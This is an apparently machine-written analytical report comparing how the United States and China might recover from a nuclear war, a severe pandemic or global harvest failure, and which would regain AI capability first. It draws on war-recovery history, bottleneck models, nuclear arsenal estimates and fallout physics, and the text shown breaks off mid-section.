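# Recovery capacity of the United States and China after a global catastrophe, and which would regain AI capability first

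## What regaining AI capability means, and after what kind of catastrophe

Recovery capacity is how much of its lost production and services a country can restore after a disaster, and how fast. The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and a catastrophe large enough to strike both, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or several years of failed harvests, would disrupt that work along with most other industry. Which country regained advanced AI first would depend mostly on factors outside AI research: how many people survived, whether they had food and electricity, which factories and computers still worked, and whether the government could still direct them.

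Whether the United States or China would regain AI capability first depends on what "regaining" means, and it can change with the type of catastrophe. Restarting a surviving data center is far easier than rebuilding the industry that makes its chips, and a country could do the first quickly but have little chance of doing the second. A pandemic kills the people who run the factories but leaves the factories standing, while a war destroys both.

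*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain today's global civilization, and notes that recovery need not recreate present institutions and technologies. AI capability could easily recover before or after the rest of society. A government might connect its first repaired power plant to a data center while most of its citizens had no electricity at home, or a country might feed and house its people for decades without producing an advanced chip.

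### Three levels of AI recovery

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a modest amount of software that uses them to turn a request into an answer. Training sets the weights by feeding enormous quantities of text, code and images through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve its predictions. Training frontier models, the most capable of the day, takes weeks or months on many thousands of AI chips, which are processors that do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known American line, and Huawei's Ascend is the best-known Chinese one. Each AI chip is fed data by high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it.

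The chips come from fabs, which are factories that build circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. The critical step is lithography, which prints the circuit patterns with light. The older method uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print finer patterns.

Running existing models is the lowest level of AI recovery. It takes a copy of the weights, enough working AI chips, electricity, cooling, and a few people who know how to set the system up. The weights are the easiest of these requirements to meet. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest model yet from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about three terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk drive. Moonshot has published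 the weights, and anyone can download, run and build on such models (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*), so copies can exist in many countries at once.

The hardware is harder to get, even in peacetime. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. After a catastrophe, far fewer people would be using the model, but a model this size would still need a group of AI chips working together because its weights do not fit in one chip's memory.

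The next level is training new frontier models. This takes the same resources in much larger amounts, mostly in one place: thousands of chips with fast connections between them, enough power to run them, training data, and researchers who can diagnose a run that goes wrong. Power cuts would slow training but not necessarily ruin it, because engineers save a run's state at intervals and can restart from the last save. A country with only just enough chips to run its old models could not train new frontier ones.

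Making new AI chips is the highest level, and it needs almost entirely different inputs from the lower levels. A fab requires lithography machines, very pure chemicals and gases, spare parts, clean water, uninterrupted power and experienced engineers. Most of the equipment and materials come from specialist suppliers in several countries. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, describes how a war could stop production. Weapons could destroy the fabs themselves, or a supplier's factory that is the only source of a critical component. A halt to shipping could cut off intact fabs from their inputs. Experts could die, flee or join the army. Any one of these might be enough to stop production, because output is limited by the scarcest necessary input.

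A country could regain the levels out of order. It could train new models on surviving chips for years without being able to make replacements, or restart an old fab for simple chips while its data centers stayed offline. When chip-making starts to matter therefore depends largely on how long the surviving machines last.

### What each catastrophe destroys and spares

| | People | Buildings and machines | Trade | Sunlight |
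|---|---|---|---|---|
| War case | Mass deaths at the targets, then more from hunger and disease | Ruins at the targets; power failures well beyond them | Stops between the rivals, shrinks elsewhere | May dim for years if cities burn |
| Pandemic case | Deaths and absence from work everywhere | Intact, but short of operators and repairs | Shrinks as ports and crews stop working | Normal |
| Harvest case | Hunger that builds over months and years | Intact | Food exports dry up | Dim for several years if smoke or volcanic dust is the cause |

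The war case is a nuclear exchange between the United States and China, with or without other states. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) covers exchanges of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation. Large exchanges could disrupt the global climate. Smaller ones would do most of their environmental damage locally or regionally, though the economic shock could still spread through trade and finance.

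That shock may be many times larger than the physical destruction, because undamaged factories also stop when they lose their suppliers. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) combined maps of industry with historical evidence on how local losses spread through supply chains. It estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure and cut world industrial output by as much as 25%. The paper did not model a war between the United States and China. The spillover from such a war could well be worse, since China makes a far larger share of the world's goods than Russia does, but this is a guess based on the mechanism, and the 25% figure is not an estimate for that war.

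The pandemic case is a disease far deadlier than COVID-19, which kills workers or keeps them at home. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025), in *Global Nuclear Effects*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, note that pandemics generally do no direct damage to infrastructure. The indirect damage could still be severe, because power stations and waterworks need operators. If enough of them are sick, dead or afraid to come in, the grid fails and the data centers lose power. Unlike in the other cases, the machines are still there when people return.

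In the harvest case, crops fail worldwide for several years, for example because smoke or volcanic dust blocks sunlight. Smoke that reaches the upper atmosphere spreads around the globe, so even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could bring the harvest case to the United States and China. The war case can turn into the harvest case in the same way. Imports would be a poor remedy. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modeled the world food trade as a network and found that a sudden loss of sunlight could cut imports by 50% to 100% in many countries.

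Data centers might keep running AI models throughout the harvest case, or a milder version of the pandemic case. "Regaining" AI would then mean something closer to keeping it, and the contest would be over how long each country stops training models and making chips while its government puts people and electricity to more urgent use.

"First" here means first of these two rivals, though other countries may recover sooner than either. Advanced chip production is heavily concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea, and if a war somehow spared them, they might keep an industry that both combatants had lost. Remote countries have a different advantage. Stoutland and colleagues discuss New Zealand, which analysts often treat as a relative haven from nuclear winter, the long cold and dark that smoke from burning cities could cause. They add that the collapse of trade, finance and digital infrastructure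 would severely strain even such a country.

### The gap before any catastrophe

The leading public models of late 2026 are American, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The best Chinese open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag in days, counting back to when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. On another index,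 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its October launch, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). All these comparisons cover public models, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A three-month lead is significant while both countries are advancing, but it matters much less if both stop. Stoutland and colleagues collected estimates of how long the US economy would need to recover from a nuclear war, and these range from a few years to 40 or 50 years. The present gap of 93 days is about 2.5% of a ten-year recovery. If one country restored power to its data centers a year before the other, that difference alone would be nearly four times the present gap.

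Open weights further narrow the gap in running models. An American data center can run Kimi K3.1 Pro today, but a Chinese one cannot run Claude unless someone steals the weights. The United States should therefore be able to run at least as good a model as China if a copy and the chips to run it survive. Running a better one would depend on the survival of the private weights, which are presumably stored on a limited number of guarded servers.

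The head start may deserve more weight, because a better model might help its owners repair a grid or redesign a factory, and a small advantage on the first day could then grow. Leads can also compound in normal times. RAND, the American policy research institute, has a framework for judging when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on a rival. But a catastrophe would reduce much of what this feedback depends on, including paying customers, investment and new chips. A separate RAND paper argues that countries which lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they withstand disruption better. It covers only disruption caused by AI itself, so it makes the idea somewhat plausible here but provides no numbers.

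### What evidence exists

No published study appears to compare how the United States and China would recover from a catastrophe that struck both, or to examine which would regain AI capability first. The available evidence covers separate parts of the question. Histories of wartime destruction show how some economies recovered in the past, and the COVID-19 record shows how both governments responded to a shared shock. Industrial statistics show what each country can make now, and crop models estimate what would grow with less sunlight. Any ranking of the two countries is an inference from these sources combined, and it becomes less certain with each one it relies on.

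The nearest precedents are Cold War studies of the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1973 two economists, Dresch and Baum, analyzed the recovery potential of both countries. In 1979 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which considered attacks on each side's oil refineries and concluded that the Soviet economy and political system would survive with less drastic changes than the American. That conclusion does not transfer to China, because China's economy is central to world trade, while the Soviet economy was largely separate from it.

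Stoutland and colleagues count more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war between the 1950s and the 1980s, but no comprehensive new effort since the Cold War ended. The old studies are hard to compare because some defined recovery as a return to prewar national product, while others looked at industrial output or at whether society functioned. The National Academies had much better climate science to draw on, but still found a "fundamental lack of data" for connecting a particular war to particular consequences for society.

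*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates civilizations that collapse and recover over a thousand years. In its model, a society under one ruler typically lies dormant for 40 to 60 years after a collapse, and one under a small group for 50 to 100. These ranges are not evidence that China would recover quickly, because Blanco and colleagues chose them as assumptions and say they are "not based on empirical observation".

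Most direct discussion of war and the AI race is informal. In *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, an online forum thread, one participant suggests that the loss of Taiwan's chip supply could leave China with about as much computing power as the United States. Another expects a halt in trade or attacks on power grids to set back AI in both countries. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither participant estimates how long the delay would last.

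The obvious place to look for recovery times is the aftermath of the Second World War. *End time economics*, an essay on the economics of catastrophe, notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki took around ten years to regain their earlier populations, and that Germany and Japan as a whole recovered strongly. It also questions how far the comparison holds. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, while the largest weapons in service today exceed a megaton.

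## How economies have recovered from mass destruction

Germany and Japan were considerable economic powers again within ten years of their defeat in 1945, and ten years later they had overtaken some of the victors in important respects. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described these recoveries in an article for the online economics library Econlib, and noted that John Stuart Mill had remarked on the same pattern in the nineteenth century. He also listed exceptions. Mayan civilization never recovered from its collapse, and centuries of Dark Ages followed the fall of Rome.

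### Bombed countries and cities

In 1977 the political scientists Organski and Kugler found that the effects of the two world wars on defeated powers faded after 15 to 20 years, and that these countries then returned to their prewar growth path. They named this pattern the "phoenix factor". *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) adds that it held for both capitalist and socialist economies.

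Standard growth theory can explain why economies recover quickly from war. If a war destroys machines but spares the knowledge and institutions that made them productive, each new machine earns an unusually high return, so investment is rapid until the country has caught up. The rival theory is the poverty trap, in which survivors are too poor to save and invest, so they never rebuild.

Organski and Kugler's result suggests that both the United States and China would eventually recover, but it is too imprecise to show which would recover first. The two countries' recovery times could differ by five years and still fall easily within Organski and Kugler's range, and that difference would far outweigh the present three-month gap in AI models.

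Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), followed 303 Japanese cities. American bombers had targeted 66 of them, destroying almost half of their buildings and two-thirds of their productive capacity. Davis and Weinstein tested whether the cities that lost most in the war grew fastest afterward, using a coefficient that equals 0 when cities recover none of their losses and −1 when they recover all of them. To isolate the effect of the bombs, they used only the part of each city's wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain. The coefficient for 1947 to 1960 was −1.05, so the typical city had regained its former relative size within 15 years of the war. After they allowed for prewar growth trends, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965.

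In a follow-up study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before.

These results measure each city's share of Japan's population, so they would look the same if the whole country had stayed poor. About 80% of the cities were almost undamaged. Bombed cities lost residents mainly because people fled. In cities with any casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of residents, and many of the survivors could return. Hiroshima is a harder test because the bomb immediately killed about 21% of its residents, but it also returned to its prewar growth trend, a little more slowly than other cities.

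Vietnam was much poorer than Japan, so bombing was more likely to trap it in poverty. American aircraft dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs there as they had in all of the Second World War. Miguel and Roland compared 584 districts, a tenth of which took about 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets. Commanders did not choose targets at random, so a simple comparison could mislead. To estimate the bombing's effect, Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South. Foreign powers had negotiated that line, and the heaviest fighting clustered around it for reasons unrelated to local economic prospects. They found no lasting adverse effect of the bombing on local poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density through 2002.

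Part of the explanation is that many bombs fell on forest and farmland, which grow back. In the North, up to half a million people worked on repairs. Managers there also split some industrial operations across several sites, a precaution China also took when it moved industry inland. After the war, the state invested more in the heavily bombed provinces. Miguel and Roland conclude that poverty traps are unlikely where a reasonably capable government tries to promote growth.

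Miguel and Roland could not measure what the war did to Vietnam as a whole, because every district shared the same national economy. In 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in neighboring Thailand, which American bombers had spared. They call this comparison speculative because the two countries differ in many other ways.

Other cases turned out worse. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) attributes lasting economic harm to the bombing of Laos, which remains one of the world's poorest countries. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports mixed findings on the Second World War. The populations of West German cities recovered much as those of Japanese cities did, but the populations of East German cities did not recover in the same way. Both parts of Germany had been bombed in the same air war, so the governments and economic systems that followed are a likely cause of the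 difference.

### Losing people and losing buildings

Japan's bombed cities kept nearly all of their people and most of those people's skills. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of losing people and losing facilities in German science. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed research facilities. Losing 10% of scientists reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect did not last. Dismissing star scientists was especially damaging because they attract other successful scientists.

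For AI, this suggests that a pandemic that killed researchers and chip engineers could do more lasting harm than a war that destroyed data centers but spared their staff. The inference is loose, because university science in the 1930s needed far less equipment than a modern chip fab does, and German scientists could replace their laboratories with equipment from industries that still existed. A nuclear war would also kill many of the specialists, who live mostly in cities.

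Ukraine is a more recent example, though it is too early to know the long-run effects. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that the Russian invasion had damaged buildings at 22% of the top universities and that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10% fewer papers. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. If leading AI researchers emigrated in the same way after a catastrophe, both the United States and China could lose them to a third country.

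### The race against shrinking stocks

Cold War planners wanted to know whether a country could recover from an attack far larger than anything in these histories. Hirshleifer surveyed the major disasters of modern times in RAND's *Disaster and Recovery* (1963), which the US Air Force commissioned. He later wrote that history does not support the popular picture of survivors regressing to savagery (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2023). In *Economic Recovery* (1965), he expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but again saw no historical reason for pessimism about ultimate recovery.

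Sidney Winter, also at RAND, started from resources instead of history. In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963), he asked how much the surviving people, machines and materials could produce at most. He called an economy viable if it could permanently support its population, maintain its capital stock and meet other urgent needs. He calculated limits rather than forecasting what would happen, and a country could fall well short of them through bad organization. He also offered tentative judgments on how large an attack would make viability unlikely without advance preparations.

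*The Effects of Nuclear War*, by the US Office of Technology Assessment, described the period after a large Soviet attack as a race to restore production before stocks ran out. Survivors would at first live on existing supplies of food, fuel, clothing and tools. The economy would become viable, in Winter's sense, once production replaced everything they were using up or wearing out. If the stocks ran out first, consumption would drop to whatever the country could still produce. This would probably depress production further, in a downward spiral that might return the United States to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages.

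Whether stocks last until production recovers depends on their size, how much production survives, and how quickly the rest returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the survivors hold enough stocks to cover all their needs for 12 months, and that production meets 30% of needs at first and rises steadily to 100%. The shortfall then averages 35% over the recovery, so the stocks are sufficient only if recovery takes less than about 34 months (12 ÷ 0.35). If production had started at 60% of needs, the average shortfall would be 20% and the country would have 60 months to recover. Surviving AI chips are also a stock that wears out, so a country that wants to keep running models needs to resume making chips before too many of the old ones fail.

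The 1979 report presented a shortage of surviving stocks as a smaller problem than organization. A much smaller population would be sharing the stocks, and medicines were probably the only essential that would be desperately short at first. The report judged that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favorable circumstances. However, people will not leave home to work if they expect looters, and they need some form of payment. Barter is inefficient, and ration cards for workers require a stronger government than the survivors would be likely to inherit. A national survey of surviving goods would help, but owners might hide their goods for fear that officials would seize them.

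*The Effects of Nuclear War* expected the Soviet government to keep control through rationing, internal passports and command of transport. The country's long experience of central planning would also have let the government adjust an existing system instead of inventing one. The report left open whether a command economy would therefore do better. It did not expect an attack on military forces alone to threaten the economic viability of either country, so the size and targets of an attack mattered more than the economic system.

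Others thought these studies too hopeful. An analysis for the Cato Institute argued that planners had greatly understated the damage nuclear war would do to a complex industrial society. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, another study from the time, lists epidemics, inadequate life support, ecological effects and economic breakdown as obstacles to recovery. No one has been able to settle the dispute with data, because no industrial country has lost most of its major cities at once.

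### The bottleneck model

Factories, workers and power are of limited use without each other. The simplest way to represent this is to assume that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every input. The scarcest input then sets the limit:

Output = the minimum over inputs of (surviving input ÷ input needed per unit of output)

Suppose a country made 100 units of goods before the catastrophe, and each unit required one unit each of factories, workers and power. Afterward, 60% of the factories, 80% of the workers and 30% of the power supply survive. The country has only enough power to make 30 units of goods, so half of the surviving factories and 50 of the 80 remaining units of workers stand idle, though some of those workers could help to repair the power supply.

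Rebuilding every factory would leave output at 30%, while doubling the power supply would raise it to 60%. Factories would then limit output, and more power would add nothing. Average survival is therefore a poor guide to which country would recover first. The country in the example kept 57% of its inputs on average, but a rival that kept only 45% of each input would produce 50% more.

The model applies to a single industry as well as to a whole economy, and the results can differ. If data centers had used 5% of the prewar power supply, the surviving 30% would be enough to run all of them, provided the power could reach them and the government was willing to leave other users short. AI could then recover well before the general economy. Chip-making is less likely to recover early because it depends on so many other industries.

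Total repair time depends on whether the jobs can overlap. Suppose the power supply takes 6 months to repair, a factory 12 months, and the plant that makes the factory's materials 9 months. With enough workers and equipment to do all three at once, production restarts after 12 months, when the slowest job is finished. If one crew has to do them in turn, it takes 27 months. If work on the factory cannot begin until the power is back, but the materials plant can be repaired separately, it takes 18 months, and finishing the materials plant early would not shorten that.

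Industries that need many inputs tend to recover more slowly, even if every repair happens in parallel. If ten inputs each have a 90% chance of returning within a year, independently of one another, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. With 50 inputs, it is about 0.5%. These figures exaggerate the problem because real repairs are not independent, and one restored power line or railway can bring back many suppliers together. But the same effect means that chip-making could take far longer to return than any one of its suppliers.

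### What past recoveries had

Hirshleifer distinguished disasters that strike a community from those that strike a whole society. The Allied firebombing of Hamburg in July and August 1943 was the first kind. The raids destroyed about half of the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of those at risk. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate again within days, and the central bank reopened on the seventh day. Within a few months the city had regained 80% of its former productivity. But the rest of Germany was still functioning and permanently took in around 500,000 of Hamburg's people.

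After a nuclear war, undamaged regions would have to fill that role. *The Effects of Nuclear War* says the Soviet Union's chances of reaching viability would depend largely on these regions, which would take in evacuees, send out rescue teams and produce as much as they could. Most of the United States and China might be able to do this after a small exchange, but perhaps not after a large one. In the harvest case, no region would have normal crops to draw on.

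A shared catastrophe would also deprive both countries of foreign suppliers. After 1945, Japan and West Germany could buy machines and materials from an American economy that the war had left intact. In a war between the United States and China, neither could buy from the other, and their other trading partners might also be short of goods. In the pandemic case, foreign factories would be short of workers at the same time as American and Chinese ones.

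Aid would shrink for the same reason, though its importance to past recoveries is harder to judge. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96% from 1947 to 1960, and Davis and Weinstein found that reconstruction spending explained less than one percentage point of that growth. But they counted only money aimed at particular places. Most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies went to the country as a whole, so they could have helped Japan a great deal without affecting the result.

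A shared catastrophe would also interrupt the flow of knowledge. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied how the First World War and the boycott that followed affected science by cutting scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Basic science declined, and so did its use in new technology. A similar interruption would hinder training better AI models more than running old ones, which requires no new research.

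Working institutions are the one advantage that could survive in all three cases. Hirshleifer thought them decisive in society-wide disasters. By the end of the civil war that followed the Russian Revolution, industrial production had fallen to about 20% of its prewar level. The economy got worse after the war ended, as the Bolsheviks extended their attempt to abolish markets and requisition crops. Recovery began almost immediately after they restored money and some private trade in 1921. In his 1963 study, quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021), Hirshleifer identified threats to property and the disruption of money as causes of collapse even where nothing visible had been destroyed.

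He also described how a government could start such a collapse by accident. Food runs short, and officials cap its price to keep it affordable. Farmers then send less to the cities. City dwellers turn to black markets or travel to the countryside to barter, and some leave for good, so industrial production falls. If the government responds by seizing crops, farmers may stop growing a surplus. This process had begun in Germany and Japan by the end of the war, but reforms restored working prices before it went as far as it had in Russia.

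Hirshleifer strongly favored markets, which is a reason for caution about his examples. But Vietnam's bombed districts recovered under a government that centrally planned the economy until the late 1980s. The histories support the broader conclusion that recovery needs some way to keep food reaching the people who do the repairs.

The closest precedent for the pandemic case is the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, which killed a large share of Western Europe's population but left its fields and buildings standing. Hirshleifer (1966) examined it in *Disaster and Recovery*, a separate study from his 1963 survey with the same main title. Society did not collapse, but most medieval Europeans lived by farming and could feed themselves locally, while a modern city depends on distant farms, power stations and water treatment. A modern economy did rebound from COVID-19, but that disease killed a far smaller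 share of people.

### How far substitution helps

The bottleneck model is too pessimistic where people can use substitutes. Hirshleifer's examples are tents in place of houses and trucks in place of trains. Workers can also work longer hours, and retirees can return to their jobs. In Vietnam, repair crews bypassed bombed bridges with dirt fords and pontoons.

In the model, substitution reduces the amount of an input needed per unit of output. If the country in the example found ways to use a quarter less power per unit, its output would rise from 30% to 40% (30 ÷ 0.75). Using half as much power would raise it to 60%, at which point the shortage of factories would become the limit. A government can get a similar effect by closing power-intensive industries whose products people can do without for a while.

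Substitution should help most with running AI models, since operators can use older chips or smaller models, serve fewer people, or accept slower answers. Training can also continue on fewer chips if it takes longer, though a run stretched over several years might no longer produce a frontier model. Substitution is hardest in chip-making, because fabs have no replacement for lithography machines comparable to using trucks in place of trains.

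## War damage and civil defense

What each country has left to rebuild with after a nuclear war depends first on how many warheads reach it and where they explode. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and Russia about 4,400, in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reports SIPRI's range for the two largest stockpiles as 3,700 to 4,400, so the US figure is about 3,700.

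| January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Of these, deployed with missiles and aircraft | over 1,700 | over 1,700 | perhaps up to 34 |

A nuclear exchange between only the United States and China would probably hurt China more. The United States has six times as many warheads, and about 50 times as many ready to use. China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles, so an American first strike could destroy many of them in storage. The imbalance would be smaller in practice, because the United States would have to hold back much of its arsenal to deter Russia. China could still do terrible damage with few warheads.

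### The 2006 simulations

The most detailed public estimates of nuclear damage to these two countries are 20 years old. In *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning*, Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie (2006) simulated a strike in each direction for the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council. At the time, China had only 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, each with one warhead of about 4 megatons. In the first scenario, American submarines in the Pacific attacked those missiles in their silos, which the simulation placed near Luoning in Henan province. In the second, the 20 missiles hit 20 large American cities.

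| Simulated strike | Warheads | Killed or injured | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US attack on 20 silos | 20 of 455 kilotons, exploding on the ground | 11.2 million | 3.5 million |
| US attack on 20 silos and 20 decoys, or repeat strikes | 60 of 455 kilotons, exploding on the ground | 26.2 million | 11 million |
| Chinese attack on 20 cities | 20 of 4 megatons, exploding in the air | 41 million | 16–26 million |
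| Chinese attack on 20 cities with a newer missile | 20 of 250 kilotons, exploding in the air | 12 million | 3–6 million |

The United States fares worse than China on these numbers, and much worse as a share of population, because the Chinese warheads were aimed at city centers and the American warheads at missiles in a thinly populated area. Blast, heat and initial radiation caused less than 2% of the casualties in China. Fallout caused the rest, mostly in Henan, Anhui and Jiangsu. Kristensen and colleagues expected an attack on all of China's nuclear forces and its political leadership to do significantly more harm than the one they simulated.

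The claim that China would lose more assumes a broad American attack, which the United States might not make. Kristensen and colleagues cite a report that US Strategic Command considers attacks aimed at an enemy's industry and resources contrary to the law of armed conflict. If American planners kept to that view, more Chinese factories would survive than one would expect from the number of warheads. This would be weak protection, though, because a port, a power station or an electronics plant can also be a military target.

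The simulations also show that additional warheads cause far fewer casualties each once the large cities have been hit. When Kristensen and colleagues added 55 warheads of 250 kilotons, aimed at medium-sized American cities, total casualties rose from 41 million to just over 50 million. The first 20 warheads averaged about two million casualties each, and the next 55 perhaps 200,000.

### How the balance could change

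Russia could enter a nuclear war between the United States and China by mistake, because Russian officers would have minutes to decide whether incoming warheads were headed for another country. American land-based missiles would have to fly over Russia to reach China, which is one reason the 2006 scenario used submarines. The shortest route from Luoning to the United States also crosses Russia. A Chinese missile would need a range of more than 17,000 kilometers to avoid Russia, and the missile in the simulation had a range of about 13,000 kilometers.

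If Russia joined on China's side, the American advantage in warheads would disappear. The United States would have to divide its warheads between two enemies while more than 1,700 deployed Russian warheads threatened its own territory. Russia could also attack the 400 or so American missiles in silos on the northern plains. China has too few warheads to do that, since two for each silo would take about 800. Ground explosions at the silos would spread fallout across the Midwest, as the simulated strike on Luoning spread it across eastern China. An exchange this large could also darken the sky and turn the war case into the harvest case.

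A limited war would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would probably take place near China. In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American policy institute, ran an exercise on a nuclear conflict over Taiwan with 15 academics, military officers, congressional staff and policy analysts. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) report the exercise's main finding, that a conventional war over the island could lead to the use of nuclear weapons without automatically escalating to an all-out exchange. The targets they discuss are the invasion fleet, Taiwan's beaches, the ports where Chinese troops embark, and the American base on Guam. Only the ports are on either country's mainland, and they are in China. The United States could come out of such a war with its cities, power grid and data centers undamaged, though it might lose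 its supply of chips from Taiwan.

Keay and Peters also give percentages, which come from a language model rather than the human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sides 100 times in each of four scenarios. In the baseline scenario, China won 32% of the runs, the United States won 21%, and 2% ended in catastrophic escalation. When the United States used nuclear weapons early against the invasion force, a general exchange followed in about 14% of the runs. The researchers had written a theory of escalation into the model's instructions, so the results illustrate that theory and are poor evidence of the actual odds. Keay and Peters also argue for more American short-range nuclear weapons, and the United States won most often in the scenario with more of them.

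China's buildup is more predictable. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) reports that China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 620 today, and cites a US Defense Department projection of more than 1,000 by 2030. If the American stockpile stays the same size, its advantage will shrink from about 13 to 1 in 2019 to less than 4 to 1 in 2030. China would still have only about a quarter as many warheads as either Russia or the United States, according to SIPRI, as summarized by Defence Industry Europe.

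The buildup mainly gives China confidence that enough weapons would survive to strike back. Zhang argues that this was its purpose, because American missile defenses and accurate weapons had begun to threaten a small force. If an American first strike destroyed four-fifths of today's warheads, about 124 would remain. That is more than the 75 that caused 50 million casualties in the 2006 estimate, although most of them would probably be less powerful than the old 4-megaton type. China has also built some 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020, and the Defense Department believes it is preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads arrive. If that works, an attacker will no longer be able to destroy the missiles in their silos.

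The new silos could expose China to more fallout, because an attack on them would take many times more ground explosions than the 20 in the 2006 scenario. The deserts are farther from dense populations than Luoning is, but one of the fields is in Inner Mongolia, where the prevailing winds blow toward Beijing.

### Where people and industry are

China has about four times as many people as the United States, spread over more big cities. The 20 largest metropolitan areas in the United States hold more than a third of all Americans, while China's 20 largest municipalities hold about a fifth of all Chinese. These areas are not fully comparable, because Chinese municipalities include considerable farmland. Still, a small attack on the biggest cities would kill a larger share of Americans than of Chinese, and it would take a large attack to kill a similar share of Chinese.

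About 94% of Chinese people live in the eastern 43% or so of the country. Four coastal provinces, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang, produce about a third of China's economic output. The American economy is about equally concentrated, with slightly more than a third of output coming from California, Texas, New York and Florida. But those states cover more than twice the area of the four provinces and are spread across the country. Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang form an almost continuous strip around Shanghai, where one group of strikes could close the ports, block the railways and contaminate the farmland of all three. China's main reserve of industrial capacity is inland, in cities such as Chengdu and Chongqing.

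Both national governments are obvious targets. The 50 US state governments raise their own taxes and could run much of daily life without Washington, whereas Chinese provinces take direction from the party leadership in Beijing.

Chinese city dwellers mostly live in concrete apartment blocks, which put more people within range of a single explosion but protect them well from fallout. American suburbs have fewer people per square kilometer, usually in wooden houses that stop little radiation.

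### How shelter works

Blast and fallout require different kinds of shelter. The blast wave knocks down buildings and arrives within seconds to a minute or two, so people need to be in a strong underground shelter before it hits. Ordinary buildings do not help much against blast. In the 2006 simulations, the explosions' immediate effects injured or killed slightly more people indoors than outdoors.

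The distance at which a given blast pressure occurs grows with the cube root of a bomb's energy. A 4-megaton warhead has 16 times the energy of a 250-kiloton one, but it destroys buildings over an area only about 6.3 times as large (16 to the power of two-thirds). Sixteen of the smaller warheads, spread out, would therefore destroy buildings over about two and a half times as much ground as a single large one. China's move to smaller warheads therefore reduces the damage from each missile by a smaller proportion than it reduces the megatonnage.

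Fallout is radioactive dust. When a bomb explodes high in the air, its debris stays aloft as very fine particles and loses most of its radioactivity before coming down. When the fireball touches the ground, the debris sticks to soil and falls over the following hours, sometimes hundreds of kilometers downwind. People shelter from fallout by putting heavy material and distance between themselves and the dust. A building's protection factor is the dose a person would receive outside divided by the dose inside.

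Time does much of the work. The dose rate falls about tenfold for each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A place with 1,000 units per hour at 1 hour will have 100 at 7 hours, 10 at 49 hours and about 1 after two weeks. The underlying formulas are:

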